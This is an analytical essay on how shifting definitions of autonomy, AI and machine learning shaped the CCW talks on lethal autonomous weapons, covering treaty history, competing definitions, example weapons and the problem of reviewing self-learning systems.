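# Narrow Autonomy and General AI in the Autonomous Weapons Talks: How Shifting Definitions Affected Arms Control

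## The Geneva talks and the words they used

Lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) are weapons that, once switched on, can find and attack targets without further human intervention. Since 2014 states have met in Geneva to discuss whether to ban or restrict them under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty on weapons that cause needless suffering or strike civilians indiscriminately. For most of that time the diplomats had no agreed definition of LAWS. Speakers used the same few words for a ship's gun that shoots down missiles, a drone whose software has learned to recognise tanks, and an imagined machine that understands orders or escapes its makers. It is hard to judge how much this ambiguity hindered the talks, or how much of it has passed into the debate over today's most capable AI models, without separating these meanings and understanding the CCW's unusual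 rules.

### A treaty that grows by protocols

States concluded the CCW in 1980 and opened it for signature the year after. Its bans and limits are in separate protocols, and not every party has ratified every protocol. *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons and lethal autonomous weapon systems*, by Boulanin, Davis and Verbruggen, lists five. Protocol I prohibits weapons whose fragments do not show up on X-rays. Protocol II regulates landmines and booby traps, and Protocol III limits incendiary weapons. States later added Protocol IV against blinding lasers and Protocol V on the unexploded ordnance that wars leave behind. A treaty on autonomous weapons, if the CCW ever produced one, would be a sixth protocol.

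In 2017, France and Germany argued that a ban on autonomous weapons was premature because the weapons did not yet exist. A number of non-aligned states objected. Protocol IV was the obvious counterexample, since it banned blinding lasers before anyone had fully developed them.

The 128 parties counted in Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) decide by consensus, without voting. A single objecting nation can therefore block a mandate or a decision, as a former UN High Representative for Disarmament Affairs wrote for the Carnegie Council. The rule is hardly noticeable in routine business. For instance, the chair of the expert group takes office through a written silence procedure, in which the name is circulated on paper and approved if no state objects by the deadline (United Nations, 2022).

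Under the CCW's consensus rule, a single state can block a decision. In 2018 the parties cut the next year's expert talks from ten days to seven because Russia insisted. In the UN General Assembly, by contrast, states vote. In November 2023 a resolution on autonomous weapons won 164 votes there, with five against and eight abstentions, according to the Future of Life Institute's *A Diplomat's Guide to Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2024), a handbook from a non-profit that campaigns for a treaty. Russia and India were among the five opponents, any one of which could have stopped the text under the CCW's rule.

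States that want a ban stay in the CCW talks partly because the large military powers take part. Researchers at SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, point out that any agreement would have limited effect without those powers, and that many states may see the consensus requirement as an advantage. States that want a ban could still leave and pursue one elsewhere, as others did when the CCW's amended landmine protocol fell short of a ban and they negotiated the Anti-Personnel Mines Convention outside the CCW.

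The consensus rule probably affects vocabulary too. Because any party can veto a text, the phrases most likely to survive are those that every party can read its own way. For example, the GGE's 2023 mandate asked experts to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature" (quoted in United Nations, 2025), so states could accept it whether or not they wanted a treaty. An undefined term can therefore be useful in such a forum. This is an inference from how the rule works, not evidence of what any particular delegation intended.

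### From the Heyns report to the rolling text

The subject reached diplomats as a human rights issue. In April 2013 Christof Heyns, an independent UN expert on unlawful killing, reported to the Human Rights Council on what he called "lethal autonomous robotics". In his *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (2013), he asked states to adopt national moratoria and called for a high-level panel to work out an international policy. The Council discussed the report on 30 May. According to *States discuss UN expert report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'*, by the British campaign group Article 36, states had never before discussed fully autonomous weapons in an international forum. That November the CCW's parties agreed to a French proposal to take the matter up. This narrowed the subject, because the CCW belongs to international humanitarian law, which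 governs how parties to an armed conflict may fight, whereas Heyns had also worried about robots that kill outside armed conflict.

Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* lists the events that followed. States held informal meetings of experts in 2014, 2015 and 2016. The parties hold a review conference about every five years, and the fifth, in December 2016, set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). The group first met in November 2017, after an earlier session was cancelled because parties had not paid their dues. In 2019 the parties endorsed eleven guiding principles, including that international humanitarian law applies to these weapons and that people remain responsible for decisions to use them. The GGE then failed to agree on a substantive report for the Sixth Review Conference in December 2021, which did little more than extend the group's work.

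The 2023 mandate led to the rolling text, a draft of possible treaty elements that the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, proposed in 2024 and that delegations reworked session by session. On 4 September 2026 the GGE adopted by consensus a final report that at last included a characterisation of LAWS. Austria's delegate was only partly pleased, and complained the following week that a few delegations had proposed deletions and changes, some of them fundamental, at the last minute, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a machine-made transcript of the preparatory meeting. The report then went to the review conference in November 2026.

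### Six terms

An *automated weapon* follows pre-set rules and reacts in a fixed way to a given input. An anti-vehicle mine, for example, explodes when enough weight presses on its plate, no matter who is driving.

In these talks, *autonomy* describes a relation between a machine and its users. A machine is autonomous in a task if it carries out that task without human intervention. Heyns borrowed a definition that both the US Department of Defense and Human Rights Watch accepted at the time. It covered robotic weapons that, after someone switches them on, can choose and attack targets with no more help from a human operator. Israel's Harpy, for example, detects, attacks and destroys radar transmitters on its own after its operators launch it.

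Heyns tried to distinguish automatic machines from autonomous ones. Automatic machines, such as household appliances, work in structured and predictable surroundings, while autonomous ones can function in open, changing surroundings, so their actions may be unpredictable. This distinction has never held up very well. The UN's Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) lists landmines among the common weapons with autonomous functions, though a mine's reactions are about as fixed as a household appliance's. Heyns had trouble with his own terms as well. He named the Harpy among systems already in use, and in the same paragraph wrote that nobody had yet deployed robots with full lethal autonomy. Yet the Harpy, as he described it, fits the definition he had given seven paragraphs earlier. Perhaps he meant the word "full" to mark the difference, but he did not explain what it added.

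*Machine learning* is a way of making software by fitting a program to data instead of writing every rule by hand. A spam filter, for example, can learn from messages people have thrown away. Artificial intelligence (AI) is the general name for software that performs tasks we associate with human thinking. Machine learning is only one part of AI, because programs that run on hand-written rules can also perform such tasks.

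*Narrow AI* handles one task or a small set of them. A program that picks out vehicles in aerial photographs is narrow, however good it gets, because it can do nothing else. *General AI* would be able to do most intellectual tasks that people can do. For example, a single system could learn and do any desk job in a foreign ministry, from translation to budgeting to legal advice, as a new recruit does. *Superintelligence* means AI that far exceeds people at nearly all such tasks, such as a system that planned better than every general staff and did better research than every laboratory.

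Of these terms, only autonomy describes what people do after they switch the weapon on. Machine learning refers to how the software was made, while narrow AI, general AI and superintelligence refer to how much a system can do and how well. A mine acts without human intervention but has virtually no intelligence, and a very capable general model that answers a staff officer's questions may have no autonomy over any weapon. Some of these properties increasingly occur together in newer weapons, but knowing one is not enough to determine the others.

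### Three slips

The conflation in the Geneva talks is applying a claim that holds for one of these notions to another without a separate argument. It happens in three places.

#### Autonomy taken for AI

UNODA states that AI is "not a prerequisite" for an autonomous weapon, because designers can also get autonomous behaviour from pre-defined tasks and sequences of actions. The drafters in Geneva eventually adopted the same idea by leaving AI out of their text. In the December 2025 version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a weapon qualifies as autonomous if it can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by a human operator, and the words "artificial intelligence" do not appear.

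People on both sides of the argument still sometimes treat autonomous weapons and AI weapons as the same thing. The Future of Life Institute warns in its guide for diplomats that autonomous weapons are "usually trained on classified data". That is a reasonable worry about weapons that use machine learning, but it doesn't apply to Phalanx, the US Navy's gun against incoming missiles. Heyns listed Phalanx among the systems that detect, track and engage targets automatically, and it dates from long before militaries trained software on data in this way. Russia, which opposes new rules, blurred the same distinction in September 2026. Asked about LAWS, its delegate answered that existing law fully covers weapons that use AI technologies and that Russia saw no convincing case for further restrictions on "these systems". This was one sentence, spoken through an interpreter, and may have been loose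 talk, but taken literally it was about AI weapons rather than LAWS.

The slip distorts the scope of any rule by leaving out old weapons that attack on their own but contain no AI, and by bringing in AI that attacks nothing. SIPRI's researchers cite decision-support systems, software that suggests targets to human officers, as Israel has reportedly used in Gaza. Such software may raise grave legal questions, but it leaves the attack to a person, and the rolling text's characterisation does not cover it.

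#### AI taken for human-like understanding

Heyns wrote that "autonomy", as engineers use the word for robots, does not mean anything like free will or moral agency. He added that sentient robots and "strong artificial intelligence", an older name for roughly what people now call general AI, were not involved. He thought popular culture gives robots human-like attributes and could lead governments to place misplaced trust in what the machines can do. Science fiction is more often criticized for making people too afraid, but a commander who believes that a targeting program understands surrender may use it where it should never be used.

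His own writing shows how hard the habit is to break. He wrote that the important element of a lethal autonomous robot is its autonomous "choice" about targets, putting the word in quotation marks but continuing to use the idea. He suggested that such weapons would change the identity of those who use force and blur the line between weapons and warriors. On legal responsibility, he compared the robot to a human subordinate, then raised doubts about how far the comparison would hold. A reader can take all this as metaphor, but can also come away picturing a mechanical soldier who needs a conscience, and then look for a definition to match. The rolling text includes a sentence to the effect that humanitarian law binds states, parties to conflict and individuals, "not machines", so the drafters evidently thought the point still needed making.

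Machines may be able to do some tasks that require judgement when people do them. Heyns left open whether programmers could one day translate concepts such as proportionality, the weighing of civilian harm against military gain, into software. It is a mistake to assume either answer just because a system uses AI.

#### A weapon without supervision taken for a machine beyond control

Heyns expected people to stay in what he called the "wider loop". They would programme the goals, decide to activate the weapon and, if necessary, deactivate it, while the weapon would turn the goals into tasks and carry them out. *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), a brief from Stop Killer Robots, the coalition that leads the campaign for a treaty, describes a similar process. A person chooses to activate the weapon, and for a period afterwards it can apply force based on its sensor readings. For a loitering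 munition, which circles an area until it finds a target, this gap in supervision ends when the munition hits something or runs out of fuel.

This does not guarantee safety. Heyns noted that a supervisor may be unable to override a robot in practice, because robots often decide in nanoseconds and the supervisor may not have access to the information behind the decision. So a commander can lose control of an autonomous weapon, as a driver can lose control of a lorry on ice. The worry that a machine might resist its operators or adopt its own goals is separate and needs different evidence.

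The Future of Life Institute argues in its guide that autonomous weapons respond to stimuli in their surroundings, which makes their behaviour "uncontrollable and unpredictable". The behaviour is unpredictable in that the user does not know exactly when or where the weapon will fire, but it does not follow that the weapon is uncontrollable. The rolling text includes ordinary controls for unsupervised weapons, such as limits on the duration, area and number of attacks, a way to deactivate the weapon in time, and self-destruct mechanisms. These controls might not work in a real war, and the institute might answer that control before launch is no control at the moment of attack. That is a serious dispute about human control, but it does not depend on a machine that disobeys its users. Only one clause in the text comes close to describing a system that rewrites its own instructions. Under that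 clause, states should ensure that a weapon cannot significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning".

### Where general AI comes in

Superintelligence is seldom the subject of CCW documents. Before the CCW took up autonomous weapons, Heyns set aside strong AI and "the Singularity", the idea that machine intelligence will one day go beyond human understanding, in one line of a footnote. The December 2025 rolling text does not address either.

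Ideas of general AI got into the talks by other routes. Some came through definitions that governments proposed, such as the British one, which a House of Lords committee in 2018 called "clearly out of step" with the rest of the world. Others came with the AI researchers who signed open letters and briefed the meetings, and with the name "killer robots". The former High Representative who wrote for the Carnegie Council has always regretted that name because it ties robots to their worst associations in film.

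## Weapons that select and attack targets on their own

On the narrowest notion of autonomy in the debate, a weapon is autonomous if, once someone has switched it on, it selects and attacks targets without further human help. This is a functional definition, based on what the weapon does regardless of how it was built. It requires very little of the machine, so it covers a great many weapons.

### Four wordings

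The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, gave its definition to the CCW's experts in April 2016. *Views of the International Committee of the Red Cross* (2016) defines an autonomous weapon as any weapon "with autonomy in its critical functions", meaning selecting and attacking targets. In the ICRC's explanation, which repeats the word being defined, to select a target is to "search for or detect, identify, track, select" it. To attack a target is to use force against, neutralise, damage or destroy it.

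Heyns borrowed his test from the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), Directive 3000.09, which sets policy for US forces. Under this test, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it needs no further intervention "by a human operator" to select and engage targets, even if an operator is watching and able to stop it. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) replaced the old directive in January 2023. Human Rights Watch (2023) noticed that the new definition drops the word "human" before "operator", but the meaning stayed the same because the glossary defines an operator as "a person who operates a platform or weapon system".

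Norway told the other delegations that it had not settled on a legal definition. *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Taddeo and Blanchard, 2022) collects twelve official definitions, including the wording Norway used in 2017. Norway described weapons that would "search for, identify and attack targets, including human beings", with lethal force and with no operator intervening. It excluded "highly automatic" weapons already in use, which operate within such tight limits of space and time that it did not regard them as fully autonomous.

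An earlier Norwegian statement, *CCW Meeting of Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, added that fully autonomous weapons act "without meaningful human control". Under that definition, nobody can tell whether a weapon is fully autonomous without first settling how much human control is enough, which was the states' main disagreement.

Switzerland, by contrast, chose a very broad definition. Its working paper covers weapons that can take over any task regulated by humanitarian law "in partial or full replacement of a human", especially in targeting. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2017), a primer by the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) for the first meeting of the GGE, explains that this definition, read literally, includes nearly every modern weapon. Even an unguided bomb might count if software had helped the staff choose it, because the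 software would have partly replaced a person.

None of the four definitions mentions artificial intelligence. The ICRC added that a machine does not need to be "conscious" or have human-like intelligence to make decisions that people have delegated to it through programming. The 2023 US directive's rules on AI apply to AI capabilities inside weapons, and a separate clause requires a senior official to set testable requirements for all the "non-AI elements". The drafters evidently thought of AI as something an autonomous weapon might or might not have. History supports this view. *Autonomy, “Killer Robots,” and Human Control in the Use of Force* (2014), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, cites homing torpedoes, which have been around since the Second World War.

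*An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015), from the same think tank, clearly explains why people keep bringing intelligence into definitions of autonomy. It argues that "autonomy" refers to three separate things: how a machine relates to the person in charge of it, how complex the machine is, and what task it performs. A toaster and a mine both work without supervision and use simple mechanical switches, but the mine is far more dangerous because of the task it performs. The functional definition specifies the task (choosing and attacking targets) and the relation to people (no intervention), but not how complex the machine must be.

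### Five weapons

People decide where to lay a landmine, when to arm it and how much weight sets it off, and the mine then explodes under anything heavy enough. The ICRC's explanation of "select" includes detecting, and a pressure plate detects a load, so on a literal reading the definition covers the mine. UNIDIR leans the other way, since people have made all the choices in advance and the mine does not "decide" whether to detonate. The US directive avoids the issue by exempting mines from the whole policy. It also exempts unguided munitions, which nobody calls autonomous, so we can infer little from the exemption about how the drafters classified mines. Norway's exception does not obviously help either, because a mine stays in one place but may lie there for years. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Armed Forces* (2018), a paper for BAKS, Germany's security policy academy, Frank Sauer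 of the Bundeswehr University Munich wrote that certain sea mines may fall under the functional definition and that Germany would have to consider exceptions for them case by case.

The Phalanx gun is an easier case. Engineers decide in advance what sort of incoming object it should treat as a threat, and the crew decide when to switch it on. According to *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof, 2018), it can then search for, detect, evaluate, track and engage a target on its own, and assess whether it has destroyed it. Because the gun selects which object to shoot and when, the ICRC and US definitions both cover it, even if a sailor is ready to switch it off. Norway would presumably leave it out, yet Norway and the ICRC hardly disagree about the gun itself. The ICRC thinks people can control such defences because they do one job, fire mostly at objects and vehicles, work in a limited area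 for a limited time, and can be shut down. Norway treats such limits as a reason not to call the weapon autonomous, while the ICRC treats them as a reason why an autonomous weapon may be acceptable.

A fire-and-forget missile needs no guidance from its operator after launch. In the simplest case, a gunner selects one tank, and the missile locks on to it and steers itself there. Because the gunner chose the target, the missile is not an autonomous weapon under the ICRC or US definition, though it could still count as one under the Swiss definition.

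Some missiles lock on after launch, when a seeker in the nose switches on near the target and homes in on what it finds. The area the seeker can search at that moment is called its "acquisition basket". The US directive classes these missiles as semi-autonomous only if the crew's tactics make it as likely as possible that the basket contains only targets an operator selected. The ICRC lists missiles fired into an area, where their sensors then select a specific object or person, among existing weapons with some autonomy in selecting and attacking. The same missile could therefore be autonomous under the ICRC's definition and semi-autonomous under the US one. Its status under the US rule depends on how the crew use it and what they know about who else is nearby, so examining the missile itself would not settle the question.

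The Harpy's operators choose the area, the launch time and the kind of target, which is any radar that is transmitting. The drone then circles for hours and determines which radar to dive into and when. Its maker, Israel Aerospace Industries, has called it both "fire and forget" and autonomous, two labels that the US directive is meant to distinguish. Because the operators do not select a particular radar, the Harpy counts as autonomous under the American test. The ICRC definition also covers it, and Norway's exception would be hard to apply to a weapon that searches a wide area for hours. Sauer goes further than most, writing that experts unanimously regard the Harpy as an existing lethal autonomous weapon and that the debate is therefore "by no means about 'weapons of the future'".

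The last weapon is the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter that carries an explosive charge. In 2021 a UN panel of experts on Libya reported that forces allied to the Tripoli government had used drones of this kind against Khalifa Haftar's retreating troops in 2020, and that operators had programmed them to attack without a data link. If so, people chose the area and the sort of target, and the drones chose what or whom to hit. The panel did not establish that any particular strike happened this way. Heller (2023) writes that fighters in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh have used weapons "with a fully autonomous mode" offensively, which leaves open whether that mode was switched on.

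The ICRC and American definitions both depend on what a weapon *can* do, so applying them does not require finding out what happened in a particular attack. If the Kargu-2 can select and attack targets alone, it is covered even when a pilot flies it by remote control throughout. The 2023 directive explicitly requires senior officials to approve weapons with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes before development and again before fielding, unless the weapons belong to an exempt group, such as certain supervised defences. This is sensible for a department that reviews its own weapons, but it is much harder to build a treaty on, because a foreign inspector would have to verify a software setting. Sauer expects that it will not be apparent "how autonomous" future weapons are.

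### What it means to select a target

Most of the difficulty in these cases comes from the verb "select". Suppose a commander loads an image of one model of tank into a weapon's memory and sends the weapon over a valley, where it finds three such tanks and destroys one. In ordinary usage, the commander selected a type of target and the weapon selected a particular tank.

UNIDIR examined two meanings of "select". If it means putting target signatures into a library, people do the selecting and the machine only finds matches, so hardly any weapon will ever select a target. The definition covers far more weapons if selecting means choosing among the available objects at the moment of attack. UNIDIR gave the example of a weapon that can recognise M1 tanks, Apache helicopters and Patriot missile batteries, and that a commander sends to hunt for any of them. The 2012 US directive did not settle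 whether the commander or the weapon selects the target. UNIDIR also noted that a commander might exploit this gap by declaring "vehicles" or "all military aged men" in a district to be the target, then calling the weapon semi-autonomous because a human had selected the target.

The 2023 directive closes most of that gap. Both versions let a semi-autonomous weapon attack "specific target groups" that an operator has selected, but the 2012 glossary did not define the term. The new glossary describes a discrete group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks or a particular flotilla, and excludes a general class of targets or a specific model of tank or aircraft. A weapon that searches for any tank of a given model is therefore autonomous under the American rules, even though a person chose the model. The American definition is now the clearest of the four about who selects the targets.

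Other writers have not always followed the American distinction between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons. Heller uses the standard definition and gives as an example the Russian Lancet drone, which circles an area fixed in advance and then attacks a "preselected target" without human intervention. This could mean that an operator preselected one particular gun, which would make the Lancet semi-autonomous by the American test, or only a type of gun, which would make it autonomous.

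Ekelhof (2017), in *Complications of a Common Language*, describes "select and attack without human intervention" as a widely used definition that seems clear at first, but whose terms people interpret inconsistently. According to Air University's *So Just What Is a Killer Robot*, Heather Roff criticized the US directive, objecting that "select" and "engage" are both open to interpretation. In 2025, delegations in Geneva were still arguing about a third verb, "identify".

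In her later article Ekelhof took the objection further, drawing on conversations with more than fifty military practitioners and on courses and exercises she attended. NATO forces follow a targeting process in six phases. Before it starts, the North Atlantic Council, the alliance's political body, approves broad sets of targets such as air defences or supply stores. A commander turns the political aims into military tasks, and staff officers then analyse possible targets, check the intelligence, review legality and rank the targets. The commander approves a list, and planners match weapons to it. A unit launches weapons only in the fifth phase, and the sixth assesses the results. Ekelhof therefore thinks that the critical function of target selection arguably happens in the second phase, among analysts and lawyers, and that the debate should be about autonomous *targeting* more than autonomous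 weapons.

Ekelhof's argument is a good corrective to the picture of a robot that decides on its own whom to kill. It works best for a target such as a bridge, where the list names the specific object and no selection is left to the weapon. It works less well for targets that move or have not yet been located. If the list gives only a category, such as "air-defence radars", someone or something must still select a particular radar, and with the Harpy the drone does this. Ekelhof also leaves out self-defence, since there is no elaborate targeting process when a missile is seconds away. This excludes Phalanx and most of the other autonomous weapons already in service. Her argument shows that people make many of the important choices earlier than the debate assumed, but not that they make all of them.

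In *Target profiles* (2020), the campaign group Article 36 proposes describing every weapon that finds and strikes targets by itself in terms of its "target profile", the set of conditions under which it will apply force. For a mine this would be a weight, and for the Harpy a radar signal. A rule could limit what goes into the profile, for instance by forbidding profiles that describe people, without anyone having to decide when the weapon selected its target. This seems a more promising basis for a treaty than another attempt to define "select".

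### A broad category and the part to regulate

A definition that covers Phalanx also covers many widely accepted weapons. Scharre and Horowitz counted at least 30 countries with defences that can engage incoming attacks on their own under human supervision, because the warning time is too short for a person to react. They concluded that a definition of autonomous weapons that captures "wide swathes of existing weapons is almost certainly wrong", since it misses what is new about the weapons people worry about. By his own account in *NOTEWORTHY* (2023), an annotated edition of the revised policy, Scharre had led the working group behind the 2012 directive, so the objection does not come from someone hostile to functional definitions. A decade later, *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) still argued that critics of autonomous weapons rely on an overly broad definition.

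The ICRC had made its definition broad on purpose. States already have long experience with weapons that select and attack targets, and can study them to learn what makes some of them acceptable and which new developments should cause concern. The ICRC also reported that many experts see no clear technical line between "highly automated" and "autonomous" weapons, and it argued that the core legal and ethical questions are the same for both. Sauer admits that it may feel odd to call a decades-old Patriot battery fully autonomous, but he sees no harm in it, because shooting down shells and missiles was unproblematic before anyone adopted the definition and remains so.

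UNIDIR answered the objection most directly by distinguishing between defining a category of weapons and deciding which part of that category needs rules. It suggested that states first agree on a wide description of all autonomous systems, then identify the uses that might cause problems, and then discuss what to do about them. On this view, a state can admit that Phalanx is an autonomous weapon without conceding that it should be restricted.

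The United States already does something like this in its national policy. Its definition covers operator-supervised defences, but a separate paragraph exempts them from senior review if they protect bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks and select only materiel (equipment as opposed to people) as targets. Sauer recommended a similar arrangement for Germany, in which the armed forces would adopt the functional definition and require a human operator to approve each target, except when fixed defences fire under time pressure at inanimate military objects. Both schemes accommodate these defences through exceptions, so neither needs a special meaning of "autonomous" to protect them.

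The separation was harder to maintain in Geneva. The GGE's 2017 report, which Taddeo and Blanchard summarise, did encourage a working definition "without prejudice" to which systems states might later regulate. But the delegations did not agree on even the broad category. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, a disarmament campaigners' newsletter published during the talks, France and Italy argued at that year's meeting that autonomous weapons were only a future technology, while Egypt said they could include existing systems.

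UNIDIR suspected that some states were avoiding a wide definition for fear that it would call the legality or legitimacy of their present weapons into question. The fear had some basis, since by October 2017, 19 states had declared support for a pre-emptive ban without a common definition of what they wanted to ban. When some delegations are already asking for a ban on "autonomous weapons", a state needs considerable trust to let others classify its air defences as such, whatever the working paper says about prejudice. UNIDIR's distinction is logically correct and answers the complaint that a broad definition must be a mistake, but it could not create that trust.

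### Technology, people or functions

UNIDIR sorted the definitions then in circulation into three approaches, according to what each one describes.

The technology-centric approach defines a weapon by its technical features, as the CCW has usually done. This suits autonomy badly because engineers can add autonomy to almost any weapon, often to one part of it, and a description of today's most advanced equipment soon goes out of date. Technical features also may not separate the cases that states care about. A laser that shoots down drones in defence is physically identical to one that attacks other things, and a driverless supply lorry with a gun to protect its cargo might fall outside the definition because nobody designed it as a weapon. UNIDIR also observed that many governments do not feel fluent enough in the technology to join such a discussion.

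The human-centred approach focuses on how much control or judgement people must keep, and it produced phrases such as "meaningful human control" and the American "appropriate levels of human judgment". Delegates without technical training can take part on equal terms, and the approach fits humanitarian law, which assigns responsibility to people. It is hard to apply in practice because automation changes how people behave around machines, often for the worse, and a system is difficult to test when the human operator is one of its parts.

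The task or functions approach underlies the ICRC's definition. It does not depend on any particular technology, and it is simple enough for many states to accept. UNIDIR noted that it may be too broad in two ways. It covers existing weapons, and modern forces also use many systems not attached to any weapon to help "select" targets, so it may be hard to say where the weapon ends. The analysts and software in Ekelhof's second phase raise the same problem.

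UNIDIR thought the approaches complemented one another if states took them in the right order. States should first agree on the role they want people to keep, then identify the functions where autonomy might threaten that role, and consider technical features last. Many states have since tried something close to this, but it requires them to start with a very hard question. UNIDIR recorded in 2017 that the governments endorsing "meaningful human control" had no shared definition of that either.

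## Machine learning enters the talks

When the GGE first met, in November 2017, the functional definitions in circulation did not mention artificial intelligence. But two months earlier the group's chair, Ambassador Amandeep Singh Gill of India, had sent delegations a "food-for-thought" paper to start the discussion. It covered the state of the technology and how armed forces were building it into particular systems. According to UNIDIR, the paper explicitly brought the relevance of AI "to the fore", along with the problems of verifying what an autonomous system will do and inspecting how it works. Gill also asked whether an enemy could hack such weapons.

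AI had come up before. According to the Carnegie Council's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and other experts told the second informal meeting, in 2015, that AI was progressing rapidly and that states should act soon. But their briefing was one of many contributions, whereas Gill's paper came from the chair. It is listed first among the ten working papers in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2017 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. The titles of the other nine, nearly all from states, refer to autonomy, definitions, weapons reviews and "emerging technologies", but not to AI. Titles are a rough guide, but these suggest that the chair focused on AI more than the delegations did.

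The group's mandate also steered it toward machine learning, because states had asked it to study "emerging technologies in the area of" LAWS, and in 2017 that meant machine learning. A ship's gun that has fired at missiles for decades can be more autonomous than a drone with image recognition, but it is not an emerging technology.

AI was also in the news that autumn. A few weeks before the meeting, DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing 4.9 million games against itself. After three days it beat an earlier version, which had first studied human games, by 100 games to none. Vladimir Putin had recently announced that whoever led in AI would rule the world. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Outreach at the UN in New York* records that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, told states there that rapid advances in AI should give impetus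 to the Geneva talks. In *Remarks by Paul Scharre to the United Nations Group of Governmental Experts*, Scharre (2017) said that AI and autonomy were both "rapidly advancing" and that autonomous weapons were already possible for simple missions. None of these speakers defined autonomy as AI, but they mentioned the two together so often that a listener could easily take progress in one for progress in the other.

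UNIDIR tried to separate intelligence from autonomy in a second primer, published in 2018 and devoted to AI. It defined intelligence as the ability to determine the best course of action, and autonomy as the freedom to take it. A chess grandmaster whose hands are tied is intelligent but has no autonomy. UNIDIR added that machines do not become autonomous just by becoming more intelligent, because people choose how much freedom to give them.

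The same primer opened with AlphaGo Zero, though, which drew an objection from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), an association of scientists, lawyers and policy experts that wants a ban. ICRAC's *Unpriming the pump* criticizes a guide for non-technical readers for starting with a claim of "rapid advances" and using a game-playing program as the evidence. That criticism of the opening is fair. UNIDIR itself conceded that the program had no direct military applications, and that its success depended on a clear goal, a constrained environment and a problem that computers could simulate. War does not reliably provide any of these conditions. However, UNIDIR was more accurate about the pace of AI. ICRAC's *Memorandum for delegates at the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2017) had told diplomats that the techniques had not improved much since the 1980s and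 that progress was "spreading sideways rather than moving upwards", which now looks wrong.

### Frozen models and models that keep learning

A machine-learning model is a large set of numbers, usually called weights, and a procedure that uses them to turn an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as "tank" or "lorry". In the most common kind of training, software compares the model's answers with the correct ones and adjusts the weights to reduce the error, over thousands or millions of examples. Engineers can then stop training and copy the finished weights into the weapon. If nothing that happens in the field alters the weights, the model is called frozen, and a drone uses the same model in war that was tested on the range.

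Freezing a network after training also reduces the hardware a weapon must carry. AlphaZero, DeepMind's next program, learned chess and the Japanese game shogi as well as Go. According to UNIDIR, it needed 5,000 specialised chips to generate practice games and 64 more to train the network, but only four to play. A trained network can also run without its training data. An armed force can therefore train a network at home and put it in a small munition.

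If a model continues to learn after launch, its weights change. Suppose a reusable drone counts every secondary explosion after a strike as proof that it hit an ammunition lorry, and updates its model each time. If several of those lorries were parked beside barns, the model may learn to treat barns as a sign of lorries. Nobody trained it to attack barns, and an engineer who examined the version on file would not find the problem.

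This is a serious problem for the main legal safeguard on new weapons. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether its use would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Reviewers depend on tests, and a test is evidence only about the version tested. In the example, the commander is using different weights from the ones the reviewers approved.

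In *Do killer robots dream of eating sheep?*, a report on the November meeting, Acheson (2017) records that the campaign group Mines Action Canada asked delegates how reviews would ensure lawful conduct by systems that "continue to learn after the review". The question was awkward for Finland, Israel, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States, which were arguing that national reviews were the best way to deal with autonomous weapons.

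The group partly addressed this difficulty the next year. The United Nations' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018) notes that states must review any modification that significantly changes the use of an existing weapon. If a weapon modifies itself, the duty to review could arise again in the middle of a mission, with no reviewer present. A state could avoid this by forbidding learning on board. It could also let the drone collect data, then retrain the model at home and test the new version before sending it out. Learning within tested bounds might be acceptable as well, for instance if the drone may change how it steers in the wind but not how it identifies targets.

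There are good practical reasons, though, to expect most weapons that use machine learning to run frozen models, which do not keep learning after deployment. A loitering munition destroys itself when it hits its target, so it has little chance to learn from the result. Nobody in the field is available to label its images, and an enemy who knew it was learning would try to teach it the wrong things. UNIDIR described another obstacle, "catastrophic forgetting", in which a network that learns a new task tends to lose its ability to do the old one. A drone that learned to recognise a new type of rocket launcher might get worse at recognising ambulances.

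A frozen model may still fail to recognize a tank under snow if its training pictures had no snow in them, and its makers may be unable to explain why. The United Nations' *Chair's summary of the discussion of the 2019 Group of Governmental Experts* (2019) records that delegates raised both biased training data and the "black box" nature of machine learning. These problems are hard for reviewers but ordinary, because the model stays the same while they test it, and they can approve it for some surroundings and refuse it for others. A ban on learning in the field would not help with either problem.

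Learning is also different from adapting. A drone whose model weights are fixed can still steer round an obstacle that its makers never saw, because the model computes a new output for a new input.

### "Self-learning" in the reports of 2018 and 2019

The GGE's own language was less clear. In its 2018 United Nations report, the group called for further study of "self-learning", which it described as learning "without externally-fed training data", and "self-evolution", described as change "without human design inputs". Taken literally, the description of self-learning concerns where the data come from. AlphaGo Zero fits it because it learned from its own games, but it did so in a laboratory, and its makers could have frozen it at any time. A drone that updates itself from its own camera may not fit because its data come from outside, though it is debatable whether a camera "feeds" it. The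 description therefore covers a system that poses no special difficulty for weapons reviewers but may exclude the drone, which does.

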